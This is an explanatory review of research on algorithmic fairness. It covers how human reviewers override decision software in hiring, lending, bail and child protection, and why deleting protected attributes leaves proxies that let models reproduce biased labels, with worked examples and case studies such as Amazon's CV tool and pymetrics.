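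In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. This tendency could make decisions fairer when sound judgement leads an officer to reject the system's mistakes, but less fair when prejudice leads an officer to reject its corrections.

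To tell whether advice from software influenced reviewers or they merely agreed with it, researchers need to know what the reviewers would have decided without it. Suppose a recruiter always picks the man from a pair of candidates and never looks at the software's advice. The recruiter will appear to follow the software every time it recommends a man and to override it every time it recommends a woman. This looks like selective adherence, even though the advice had no influence.

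A large European Commission experiment had such a comparison group. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants came from a group of 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received a small loan and decided how much of the proceeds to return. The professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and the researchers paid them according to how well an applicant they chose had done.

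About a third of the professionals had no software. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model, which used age, education, income and an interview score. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model, which also used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and they displayed the weight each model gave each characteristic.

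The warning had no detectable effect, since the professionals followed the two models equally often. They followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more money by accepting every recommendation from either model.

Even this weak influence was enough to reverse the gender gap. Professionals without software favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. Small influences can do this because they all act in the same direction, while a reviewer's other reasons for preferring one applicant vary from pair to pair. Unaided professionals also favoured German applicants overall, but the fair model did not remove that preference.

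It is harder to say whether the professionals used the advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of candidate they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But the preferences the professionals stated beforehand predicted their choices equally well with the fair model, the generic model and no model. If the software had given people an excuse to act on their prejudices, their preferences should have predicted their choices better when they had it.

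The example of the recruiter who ignores the software suggests how to reconcile these statements. Professionals who paid little attention to the grades would agree with a model only when it happened to share their tastes. Their overrides would then reflect their own bias, which the software had not made worse. On this reading, the experiment is evidence that reviewers follow their own preferences even when the recommendation is fair, but not evidence of selective adherence.

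EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion because the generic model discriminated and reviewers' choices shifted in its direction, even though they knew it might discriminate.

The CV experiment by Wilson and colleagues also conflicts with a simple version of selective adherence, the theory that people follow advice more readily when it matches stereotypes. Some participants resisted biased advice more when it matched the usual stereotypes. Selective adherence probably happens in some settings, but designers of review processes can't assume that stereotypes will determine which recommendations people accept.

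### Overrides that narrow the gap

At the Danish job portal Jobindex, recruiters' choices made the outcome fairer to women. Kaya and Bogers compared three ways of choosing whom to contact, using data from 58,765 vacancies. Automatically contacting the software's top-ranked candidates would have produced a women-to-men ratio of 0.70. In 21,695 of the vacancies, recruiters skipped the software's list and searched the CV database themselves, and the ratio was 0.81. In the other 37,070, they consulted the list and then searched, and the ratio was 0.85.

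Recruiters who consulted the list did best in their own searches afterwards. The candidates they found in those searches had a ratio of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for those they picked from the list.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together are fairer than either alone. The evidence that combining them helps is weak, because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to consult the list, often based on the job's apparent difficulty and its industry. The two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start, and there is a sign that they did. The ratio for the software's own top picks was 0.710 where recruiters consulted the list and 0.699 across all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't consult it. The vacancies where recruiters used the list were therefore already about 0.03 closer to equality before any recruiter acted, and the total difference between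 recruiters with and without the list is only 0.04.

The comparison between software and recruiters is more reliable. Recruiters who consulted the list clearly improved on its top picks, and differences between the jobs can't explain the improvement because both figures come from the same vacancies.

How they did it is less clear, because Jobindex hides names and photos in its search results. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, but they would have had to guess candidates' gender from the rest of the CV. Kaya and Bogers also suspect that the software learned an old bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photos. If so, today's recruiters may have improved on the software simply because they couldn't see that information.

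The ratio also varied widely between occupations. In 85% of the 87 job categories, women were still less likely to be contacted than men with CVs in the same category. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.37 in telecommunications. For medical secretaries it was 2.43, meaning men were less likely to be contacted. Fairer lists do not seem to have made recruiters less successful, at least by the one measure they had, since candidates were very slightly more likely to reply positively when the ratio was higher.

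Child protection provides further evidence, with much higher stakes. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, screeners decide whether to send an investigator. An investigation can save a child but can also be intrusive and frightening, so racial gaps in either direction are a concern. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software gives screeners a risk score. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a paper on judges who resist risk assessments, summarises a study of these screeners by Cheng and colleagues. The screeners considered each family's whole situation and allowed for the software's weaknesses, which made the racial gap in investigations smaller than the software alone would have produced.

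Grimon and Mills also cite *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of decisions people made while the software displayed erroneous scores. They count it among the research showing that experts can use their knowledge of the context to partly offset an algorithm's bias.

A smaller gap in investigation rates between Black and white families is an improvement only if screeners still find the children who are in danger. Screeners could equalise the rates by ignoring serious reports about Black children, or by sending investigators to more white families for no reason. To rule out these possibilities, researchers need to know what happened to the children afterwards.

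### A randomised trial in child protection

In a 17-month trial that Grimon and Mills ran in a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decided whether to investigate reports concerning 4,681 children. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years, and a model calculated it mainly from the family's past contact with child protection. The researchers then linked the children to statewide hospital records.

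The model used neither race nor the new report. If a teacher had called that morning about a child's bruises, the team knew about the call, but it did not affect the score. The software gave a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, and nobody had to consult it, though the teams' notes show that they did in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

Children whose families were in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The improvement on a combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was significant. The teams did not investigate more families overall, so they must have chosen better which ones to investigate. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also suffered less harm later if they were in the group with scores, which suggests that the teams had become better at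 recognising safe cases.

The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since high-scoring children were hardly more likely than low-scoring ones to be investigated, with or without the software. According to Grimon and Mills, the score seems to have saved the teams some work in piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. When the score was available, the teams' notes more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was old or new.

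Without the score, Black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar risk. With the score, the rates were about the same. The score appears to have corrected the workers by giving them a reason to leave low-risk Black families alone. But this result is fragile, because only 170 of the children were Black and some of the groups in the comparison had as few as 23. Overall, investigations of Black children fell by 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The study found no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm as a result, although it was too small to exclude this.

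The gaps in hospital-recorded harm also shrank, by an estimated 50% to 80% for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children compared with others, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills withdrew after tracing it to an error in how they had used their statistics program.

Workers may also have corrected the software. The county could not legally let the software decide alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated what would have happened if it had. They conclude that the software alone would have sent investigators disproportionately to Hispanic and low-income families, and that workers' judgement prevented this. If the simulations are right, the workers and the software each offset a different bias in the other, as advocates of human review hope. The simulated result is the least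 certain part of the study, because nobody observed the software acting alone.

### What separates the good cases from the bad

No study has varied the conditions of review one at a time across these settings, so any explanation of why overrides helped in Colorado but hurt in the bail experiment relies on comparing very different situations. The most convincing explanation is that the reviewers had different information.

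The workers in Colorado knew what the caller had just reported. The online workers who judged defendants had the same facts as the model, plus the defendant's race and gender. The professionals who saw the fair model's grades also had the same facts as the model, plus gender and nationality. To improve on the recommendation, reviewers in both experiments could only weigh the same facts differently or use the protected attributes. Recruiters who see only a score and the CV that produced it are more like the reviewers in the bail experiment than the child protection teams. A conversation with the applicant or a reference from a former manager would give them information that the model lacked.

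Gaudeul and colleagues heard something similar in follow-up interviews with 13 of their participants. The professionals thought they added value by judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities, and they doubted that software could rate an interview. The experiment had given them no chance to use those skills.

Time per case probably also matters. The median worker in the bail experiment finished all 25 predictions, a tutorial and two surveys in 12 minutes, which leaves less than half a minute for each defendant. In Colorado, a quarter of the discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, and the reduction in harm was concentrated in those cases. But teams talk longer about difficult families, so the score may have helped more because the cases were hard, not because the discussions were longer. At Jobindex, the ratio swung from month to month, and Kaya and Bogers think this may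 be because managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods.

High stakes do not reliably keep bias out of overrides. Kentucky's judges were deciding whether people went home, yet they overrode most favourable recommendations without reducing the racial gap. Lack of interest therefore may not fully explain the overrides by the online workers, who could earn at most eight cents for a good prediction. High stakes make reviewers careful about mistakes they will be blamed for. A judge may face public anger if a released defendant commits a crime, but hear nothing about a harmless one who sat in jail. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

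Having to justify a decision to colleagues may work better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that such accountability reduces automation bias. In Colorado, every team had to discuss each case aloud and decide unanimously, and the software improved equity more in larger teams. Most recruiters and loan officers, however, review applications alone.

Reviewers also need to find out whether their overrides were right. In the bail experiment, the workers who were most confident in their predictions did worst, and workers' opinions of the software's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to its actual accuracy and fairness on the cases they saw. The professionals in Italy and Germany complained that they never learned how their choices turned out. Recruiters at Jobindex do get some feedback, because they can see how many of the people they contact reply positively. The gender ratio of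 the people they contacted after consulting the list rose over the 27 months of the study, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters were learning the list's strengths and weaknesses. Part of the rise must have another cause, though, since the software's own top picks moved towards equality over the same period without retraining, perhaps because the mix of CVs in the database had changed.

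Even good feedback of this kind doesn't show whether overrides favor one group over another. A recruiter learns from a positive reply that one candidate was interested, but learns nothing about an equally suitable woman whom nobody contacted. To find out which group the overrides favor, the company has to count rejections and rescues separately for women and men.

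## Why deleting a protected attribute leaves it in the data

Many organisations try to keep discrimination out of their software's recommendations by deleting the protected attribute before they train the model. The resulting model is group-blind, and computer scientists call the strategy "fairness through unawareness". The 2016 paper *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* calls this strategy ineffective because other features can reveal the deleted attribute.

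### Why organisations delete it

Organizations delete protected attributes partly for legal reasons. US courts treat any government policy that explicitly depends on race or sex as suspect from the start, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018). A private employer can also answer a claim of disparate treatment by showing that its software never received the applicants' sex. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports that most scholars have assumed deletion is enough to avoid such claims, unless someone chose the other features in order to disadvantage a group.

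Deletion is also simple, since an engineer only has to remove a column. And it looks neutral, because two applicants who differ only in sex will get the same decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this property anti-classification and write it as

$$d(x)=d(x')\quad\text{whenever}\quad x_u=x'_u$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the full records of two applicants, $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the same records without the protected attributes, and $d$ is the decision. The condition is easy to meet. An algorithm that gives everyone the same decision meets it, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out, and so does one that decides by postcode in a segregated city.

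### Redundant encoding

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, rejected deletion because other features also contain the information in the protected attribute, a problem they call redundant encoding. Someone who wants to discriminate can replace an explicit test for group membership with an almost equivalent one. Redlining, in which lenders refuse to serve particular neighbourhoods because of who lives there, is the best-known case.

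The main example is online activity. Deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide that a man is gay. An informal study predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Information encoded this way can have a discriminatory effect even if the user, the website and the advertiser are all unaware of it.

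If the encoding is perfect, deletion makes no difference to what a model can do. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, give a short proof. Suppose some calculation $g$ recovers the protected attribute $z$ from the other features $x$, so that $z=g(x)$. Then for any rule $f$ that uses the attribute,

$$f(x,z)=f(x,g(x))$$

The right-hand side uses only $x$, so a group-blind model can apply the same rule. Perfect encoding is rare, but partial encoding is common.

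Dwork and colleagues proposed instead that people who are similar for the purpose of the task should have similar chances of each outcome. They admit that defining "similar" is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. Comparing people from different groups may take human insight into how the groups' circumstances differ, which is why they speak of awareness rather than blindness.

### One district and two groups

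Suppose a company has records of 1,000 past applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The groups are equally able, but managers rated 40% of A and 60% of B as good, a difference known as label bias. In group A, 80% of people live in district N, compared with 20% of group B, and where people live has no bearing on their ability. The company deletes group membership from the records and trains a model on district, the only remaining feature.

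| | District N | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 people, 160 rated good | 100 people, 40 rated good |
| Group B | 100 people, 60 rated good | 400 people, 240 rated good |
| Share rated good | 220 of 500, or 44% | 280 of 500, or 56% |

The model therefore predicts 44% for anyone from N and 56% for anyone else. If the next 1,000 applicants have the same make-up and the company selects those with a prediction above 50%, it selects everyone who lives outside N, which is 20% of group A and 80% of group B. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points in the managers' ratings to 60 in the decisions, and the selection-rate ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.25.

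The predictions are less biased than the ratings, because on average they are only about 7 points lower for group A than for group B. The cut-off widens the gap by turning a small difference between districts into a yes for one and a no for the other. It also rejects the 100 members of group B who live in N, whom the managers had not marked down.

If the labels had been unbiased, with managers rating half of each group as good, the model would predict 50% for both districts, however segregated they were.

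### Where the penalty comes from

Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a factor that matters, the features correlated with that factor pick up part of its effect. Let $A$ be 1 for members of group A and 0 for others, and let $N$ be 1 for people who live in district N. With both features available, the predicted chance of a good rating is

$$0.6-0.2A+0\cdot N$$

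The district has a coefficient of zero, because managers rated people from the same group alike wherever they lived. But the company has deleted $A$, so the model can only use what the district reveals about it. The share of people who belong to group A is 20% outside N and 80% inside it, or $0.2+0.6N$. Putting that in place of $A$ gives

$$0.6-0.2(0.2+0.6N)=0.56-0.12N$$

The district's coefficient changes from 0 to $0+(-0.2)(0.6)=-0.12$, which is the difference between 56% and 44%. The $-0.2$ is the bias in the labels, and the $0.6$ measures how strongly the district indicates the group. The formula multiplies them, so the penalty disappears if either is zero.

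### Using the attribute to remove its influence

Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a remedy in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. The company fits the model with the attribute included, so that the attribute's own coefficient absorbs the difference between the groups. It then scores every applicant using the average value of the attribute. In the example, half the applicants belong to group A, so the prediction for every applicant is $0.6-0.2\times0.5=0.5$, whatever the district. The model can no longer rank anyone, which is right because district does not predict ability.

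The method is more useful when a feature is partly a proxy and partly informative. Suppose slow trains from district N make people late and lower their chance of doing well by 5 points. A group-blind model would give the district a coefficient of $-0.05-0.12=-0.17$, while Pope and Sydnor's method would give it $-0.05$. Dropping the district from the model would remove the unfair 12 points but also lose the 5 points of real information.

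Group A would still score 3 points lower on average in this version, because more of its members take the slow trains. If managers had marked down everyone with an address in N, regardless of group, the regression would also treat that prejudice as a genuine effect of the district and keep it.

The same comparison can serve as a test for proxies. If a feature's coefficient changes a lot when the protected attribute is added to the regression, the feature was acting as a proxy. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied this test to the prices quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula for the change's margin of error overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two regressions as independent, although both are fitted to the same prices. With that formula, the test flagged none of the insurers. With a corrected formula, the change was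 statistically significant for all 34 and large enough for concern at 16. The data describe postal areas rather than individual customers, so the result is better evidence about the test than about any one insurer.

### Biased labels and strong proxies together

If penalties are the product of label bias and proxy strength, the two should do far more harm together than either does alone. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, using five tabular and two medical imaging datasets. They also tested underrepresentation, where the training data include too few members of a group.

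They deliberately biased the training data, trained group-blind models on it, and tested the models on unaltered data. They removed members of the disadvantaged group to create underrepresentation, and changed favourable labels in that group to unfavourable ones to create label bias. They measured proxy strength by training another model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

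The table shows the resulting gap between groups. A gap of 0.08 means that, among people who deserved a favourable result, the share for whom the model's predictions were correct was 8 percentage points lower in the disadvantaged group than in the other. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes from the undamaged data.

| Data and attribute | Proxy strength | Undamaged | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
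|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06* | 0.09* | 0.48* |
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29* | 0.43* | 0.63* |
| Crime rates, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67* |
| Income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21* | 0.21* | 0.55* |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.28* |
| Credit risk, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25* |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
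| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing the whole disadvantaged group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight cases, and narrowed it in one. Changing all the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones widened the gap in six. The other two cases have the weakest proxies. In the employment data, for example, biased labels lowered the model's predictions for both groups because the model could hardly separate them.

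Ceccon and colleagues also varied proxy strength within a single dataset, which gives better evidence than comparing datasets that differ in many ways besides their proxies. They removed the features most closely linked to gender from the income data, one at a time, and label bias did less damage as the proxies weakened.

They also suggest that when labels are even mildly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether. With 20% of labels changed, leaving the group out gave better results in six of the eight cases, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. Underrepresentation can still be harmful in some settings. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research in which commercial image software often misjudged the gender of dark-skinned people, possibly because its developers had trained it on few dark-skinned faces.

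### What counts as a proxy

People who agree that proxy discrimination is wrong may mean different things by it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys the definitions and concludes that the term covers several related concerns and has no single clear meaning.

Under a statistical definition, a proxy is any feature associated with the protected attribute. District N fits this definition, but so do most facts about a person, to some degree.

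*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses a narrower, causal definition of a proxy as a feature that the protected attribute influences and that people choose to treat as an unacceptable basis for the decision. If landlords outside N turn away members of group A, group membership influences where people live, and the district can be a proxy in this sense. If group A is a church that recruits mainly in N, where people live influences whether they join, and the district is only a statistical proxy.

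People may also decide that some influences are acceptable. At Berkeley, women once had a lower overall admission rate than men, but a slightly higher one after researchers accounted for more women applying to competitive departments. Anyone who thinks department choice is a legitimate factor will see no discrimination there. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone can't generally settle such cases, because different causal histories can produce identical figures.

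Their definition also leads to a surprising conclusion about deleting proxies. Suppose a foreign-sounding name has cost people job offers, so that they have two years' less experience on average. A model that awards 5 points per year of experience takes 10 points from them even if it never receives the name. In general, if the model gives the proxy a weight $\lambda_P$, gives another feature a weight $\lambda_X$, and the proxy changes that feature by $\beta$, the proxy's total effect on the score is

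$$\lambda_P+\lambda_X\beta$$

Deleting the name sets $\lambda_P$ to zero but leaves an effect of $5\times(-2)=-10$ points. To cancel that effect, the model would have to receive the name and add 10 points for it. Deleting a proxy is enough only if the proxy hasn't influenced the remaining features.

As Weerts and colleagues explain, the US legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) instead count the use of a feature as proxy discrimination only if the feature predicts the outcome because the protected attribute does. For example, an insurer that charges more to members of a Huntington's disease support group is using membership as a stand-in for a gene. But if education both enlarges people's vocabulary and makes them less religious, a hiring model that scores vocabulary would disadvantage religious applicants without using vocabulary as a stand-in for religion. In the original example, using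 the district would count as proxy discrimination because it predicts ratings only through the group, but the part of its effect that comes from slow trains would not count.

A proxy may also consist of several features. Weerts and colleagues call this a complex proxy and give the example of a boys' school that started admitting girls. Once the school has plenty of female graduates, having attended it reveals little about a person's sex. Being over a certain age also reveals little, but everyone who attended the school and is over that age is a man. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found a similar combination in a German credit dataset, where all the applicants who were single and wanted a car loan were male. That is probably a quirk of the dataset, but a model trained on it could still use the pattern.

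Weerts and colleagues also distinguish between whether a feature reveals a protected attribute and whether a model uses that information. A photograph shows skin colour, but a model that checks whether the picture is in focus may not use it. An auditor can test whether a model uses a single feature by changing that feature and seeing whether the score changes. For instance, removing the word "women's" from CVs would show whether the model marks down CVs that contain it. Writing style is much harder to test because nobody knows exactly which changes would make a text look as though a man had written it.

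A proxy can have the same effect whether or not anyone intends to discriminate. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in an article on data mining and US discrimination law, use the term "masking" for deliberate discrimination hidden behind neutral-looking data. Prince and Schwarcz emphasise that proxy discrimination can also be accidental, because a model trained for accuracy will use whatever predicts the outcome. In the district example, nobody intended to discriminate by address, but an employer who chose the district to keep out group A would have got the same result. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly argue that a bank judging applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, will turn away creditworthy people in poor areas, whether from malice or inexperience.

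### Testing whether a feature reveals a group

US lenders need a practical way to decide which features to keep. Nirek Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart, cites research in which lenders' staff described keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables", with little guidance from regulators on which variables belong on which list. Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a test that looks for any region of a feature, such as one postcode or one range of incomes, where members of a group are concentrated.

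Common measures such as correlation average over everyone, so they can miss a narrow range of a feature where one group is concentrated. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20% of the population but about 78% of the people in one such range, yet the correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02.

The test needs a cut-off. One could flag a feature if any region of it is at least 95% one group, but this would treat small and large groups very differently. Let $\pi$ be the group's share of the population and $p$ its share of the region. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives

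$$\frac{p}{1-p}=B\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The strength of evidence $B$ is how many times as common the region is among members of the group as among everyone else. At the 95% cut-off, the odds that someone in the region belongs to the group are $0.95/0.05=19$. These odds equal $B$ times $\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the group's share of the population. If the group is half the population, $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is 1, so $B$ has to be 19. If it is 3%, $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is about 0.031, so $B$ has to be about 614. If it is 80%, $B$ only has to be 4.75.

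Suppose 300 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and 80 applicants belong to a club, 60 of them from the minority. Minority applicants are then about 97 times as likely as other applicants to be in the club, but only 75% of the applicants in the club are from the minority, so the 95% rule would not exclude club membership as a feature.

Sharma therefore fixes $B$ and calculates a separate cut-off for each group:

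$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

With $B$ at 19, the cut-off for the 3% group is 37%, and the test flags the club.

This makes the test fairer between groups, but the result still depends heavily on $B$. District N is 80% group A in a population that is half group A, so its strength of evidence is 4. It would pass at $B=19$, despite producing a 60-point gap in decisions, but fail at $B=3$, which Sharma uses in another example. Sharma leaves the choice to the lender and suggests using features that people already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. A lender that did so would measure new features against the industry's existing habits. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

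The test also examines one feature at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass it but still reveal the group when combined. Three features like district N, each with a strength of 4 and otherwise unrelated, would have a combined strength of $4\times4\times4=64$. Someone with all three would have a 98% probability of belonging to group A.

### The debate over blindness

In the district example, deleting the attribute cut the gap in selection rates from 100 percentage points to 60. If the company had given the model each applicant's group, the model would have predicted 40% for A and 60% for B, and the company would have selected everyone from B and no one from A. Where proxies are weak, as in the employment data that Ceccon and colleagues used, deletion can prevent most of the harm from biased labels. It also rules out an explicit penalty for belonging to a group,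 the most blatant kind of discrimination, and outsiders can easily check that the attribute has been deleted.

Deleting a protected attribute can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women are typically less likely than men with similar records to commit another violent crime. Suppose that, among people with a certain record, 40% of men and 20% of women would reoffend, and that four in five people in this group are men. A model that ignores sex gives everyone in the group a risk of 36%. A judge who detains everyone above 30% would detain the women because the men's higher reoffending rate raised their score. For this reason, Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions use separate risk tools for women and men.

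Removing the proxies as well can make matters worse. Income and credit history are associated with race in the United States, but a bank that stopped using them would have to rely on cruder information, and creditworthy people from poorer groups would lose their best evidence that they can repay a loan.

As a compromise, Sharma's paper proposes adjusting a proxy until it passes the test. In Californian census data, very low educational attainment pointed to one racial category. Removing education from a model that predicts income lowered its accuracy slightly, and most of the adjusted versions kept more than half of education's contribution. However, the adjustment relies on other features that may together reveal the group.

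Another compromise is to use the attribute in training but withhold it when the model makes decisions, while requiring the model to select the groups at similar rates. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 applicants to an employer that had previously hired on experience alone. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair. Because the model had to equalise the hiring rates without using anyone's sex, it rewarded long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

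They found the same pattern, on a smaller scale, in real applications to a US master's programme in computer science after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The fairness method then changed 43 applicants from accepted to rejected, including five women whose other features resembled men's. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. This would put women who had entered male-dominated fields at a disadvantage.

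Pope and Sydnor's method also hides the attribute after training, but it doesn't aim for equal rates, so it would give hair length no weight and would leave the gap in hiring that comes from experience. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any chosen level of equality, the most accurate approach is to rank people within each group and set a separate cut-off for each. In the admissions data, separate cut-offs gave only slightly more equal selection rates than the hidden-attribute method at the same accuracy, and the selection-rate ratio rounded to 0.78 for both. But separate cut-offs could raise the ratio to about 1 while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy, which the other method could not do. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) similarly found in simulations that group-blind models lost much more accuracy as the fairness requirement became stricter,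 while models that used the attribute lost little. However, separate cut-offs openly treat people differently by group, which the law often restricts.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the labels are accurate. Including sex in a model will make its predictions for women more accurate if women actually reoffend less, but including group membership will make it reproduce managers' prejudice more precisely if they underrated group A. Many datasets contain both kinds of difference. Reoffending data, for example, usually record arrests, and police may arrest one group more often than another for the same minor offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent crime instead, because researchers believe those records are less biased. An employer could likewise compare managers' ratings with sales or error rates, separately for each group, but only if it still had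 a record of each employee's group.

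## Proxies in hiring, lending and health care

The harm from a group-blind model depends on its proxies and labels, which vary between fields. An employer's records of good candidates may reflect years of prejudice. A lender's records of who repaid are more reliable, but the model may still misjudge a group because it lacks information. In the best-known case from health care, the label was accurate but measured the wrong thing.

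### Amazon's abandoned CV tool

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software to read job applicants' CVs and rate each candidate from one to five stars. The team trained the software on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters story that drew on five people familiar with the project. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

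Amazon's hiring software used unusually obvious proxies for gender. It marked down CVs that included the word "women's", and candidates from certain women's colleges, according to Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union. *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, adds that Amazon had removed names and gender from the data. It describes the training data as records of current employees rather than CVs from past applicants. With either kind of data, candidates scored well by resembling a mostly male group.

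Amazon published no figures for the gap between women and men. According to Dastin, the results were almost random when the company shut the project down, so bias may not have been the only reason. Amazon's own specialists, who could compare scores across many CVs, noticed the bias. INSEAD Knowledge attributes the discovery to their access to data on gender.

### Four million applications to 156 employers

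Software can also produce gaps between groups without reading a CV. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screened applicants for employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications that about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. The inputs did not include names or race, and the company also tried to remove bias from each model.

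Bommasani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule to each position, comparing each group with the most-recommended group. They counted a gap as adverse impact only if it was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
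| Share of the group's applications that went to one | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most-recommended group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 25.87% and 14.74% are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers themselves, presents them as shares of applicants. They also don't measure how many people lost a recommendation, since many applicants to these positions got one and others would have missed out anyway. The 11,513 extra recommendations equal about 7% of all applications from Black applicants, and the 29,320 equal about 4% of those from Asian applicants.

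None of this is visible in the pooled data. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Asian and Black rates are 0.91 and 0.90 times the white rate, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published pooled figures that showed no cause for concern.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and the software recommends 80 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones. For a finance job with the same number of applicants, it recommends 40 Black and 60 white. Each group gets 120 recommendations from 200 applications, so the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 1 overall, but it is 0.67 for the finance job. The higher rate for the warehouse job doesn't help a Black applicant who wants to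 work in finance. The US guidelines were also meant for individual jobs at individual employers, so Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately.

Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some low ratios by chance. The researchers corrected for this, and without the correction the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6%. Missing data probably lower the measured share. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given theirs.

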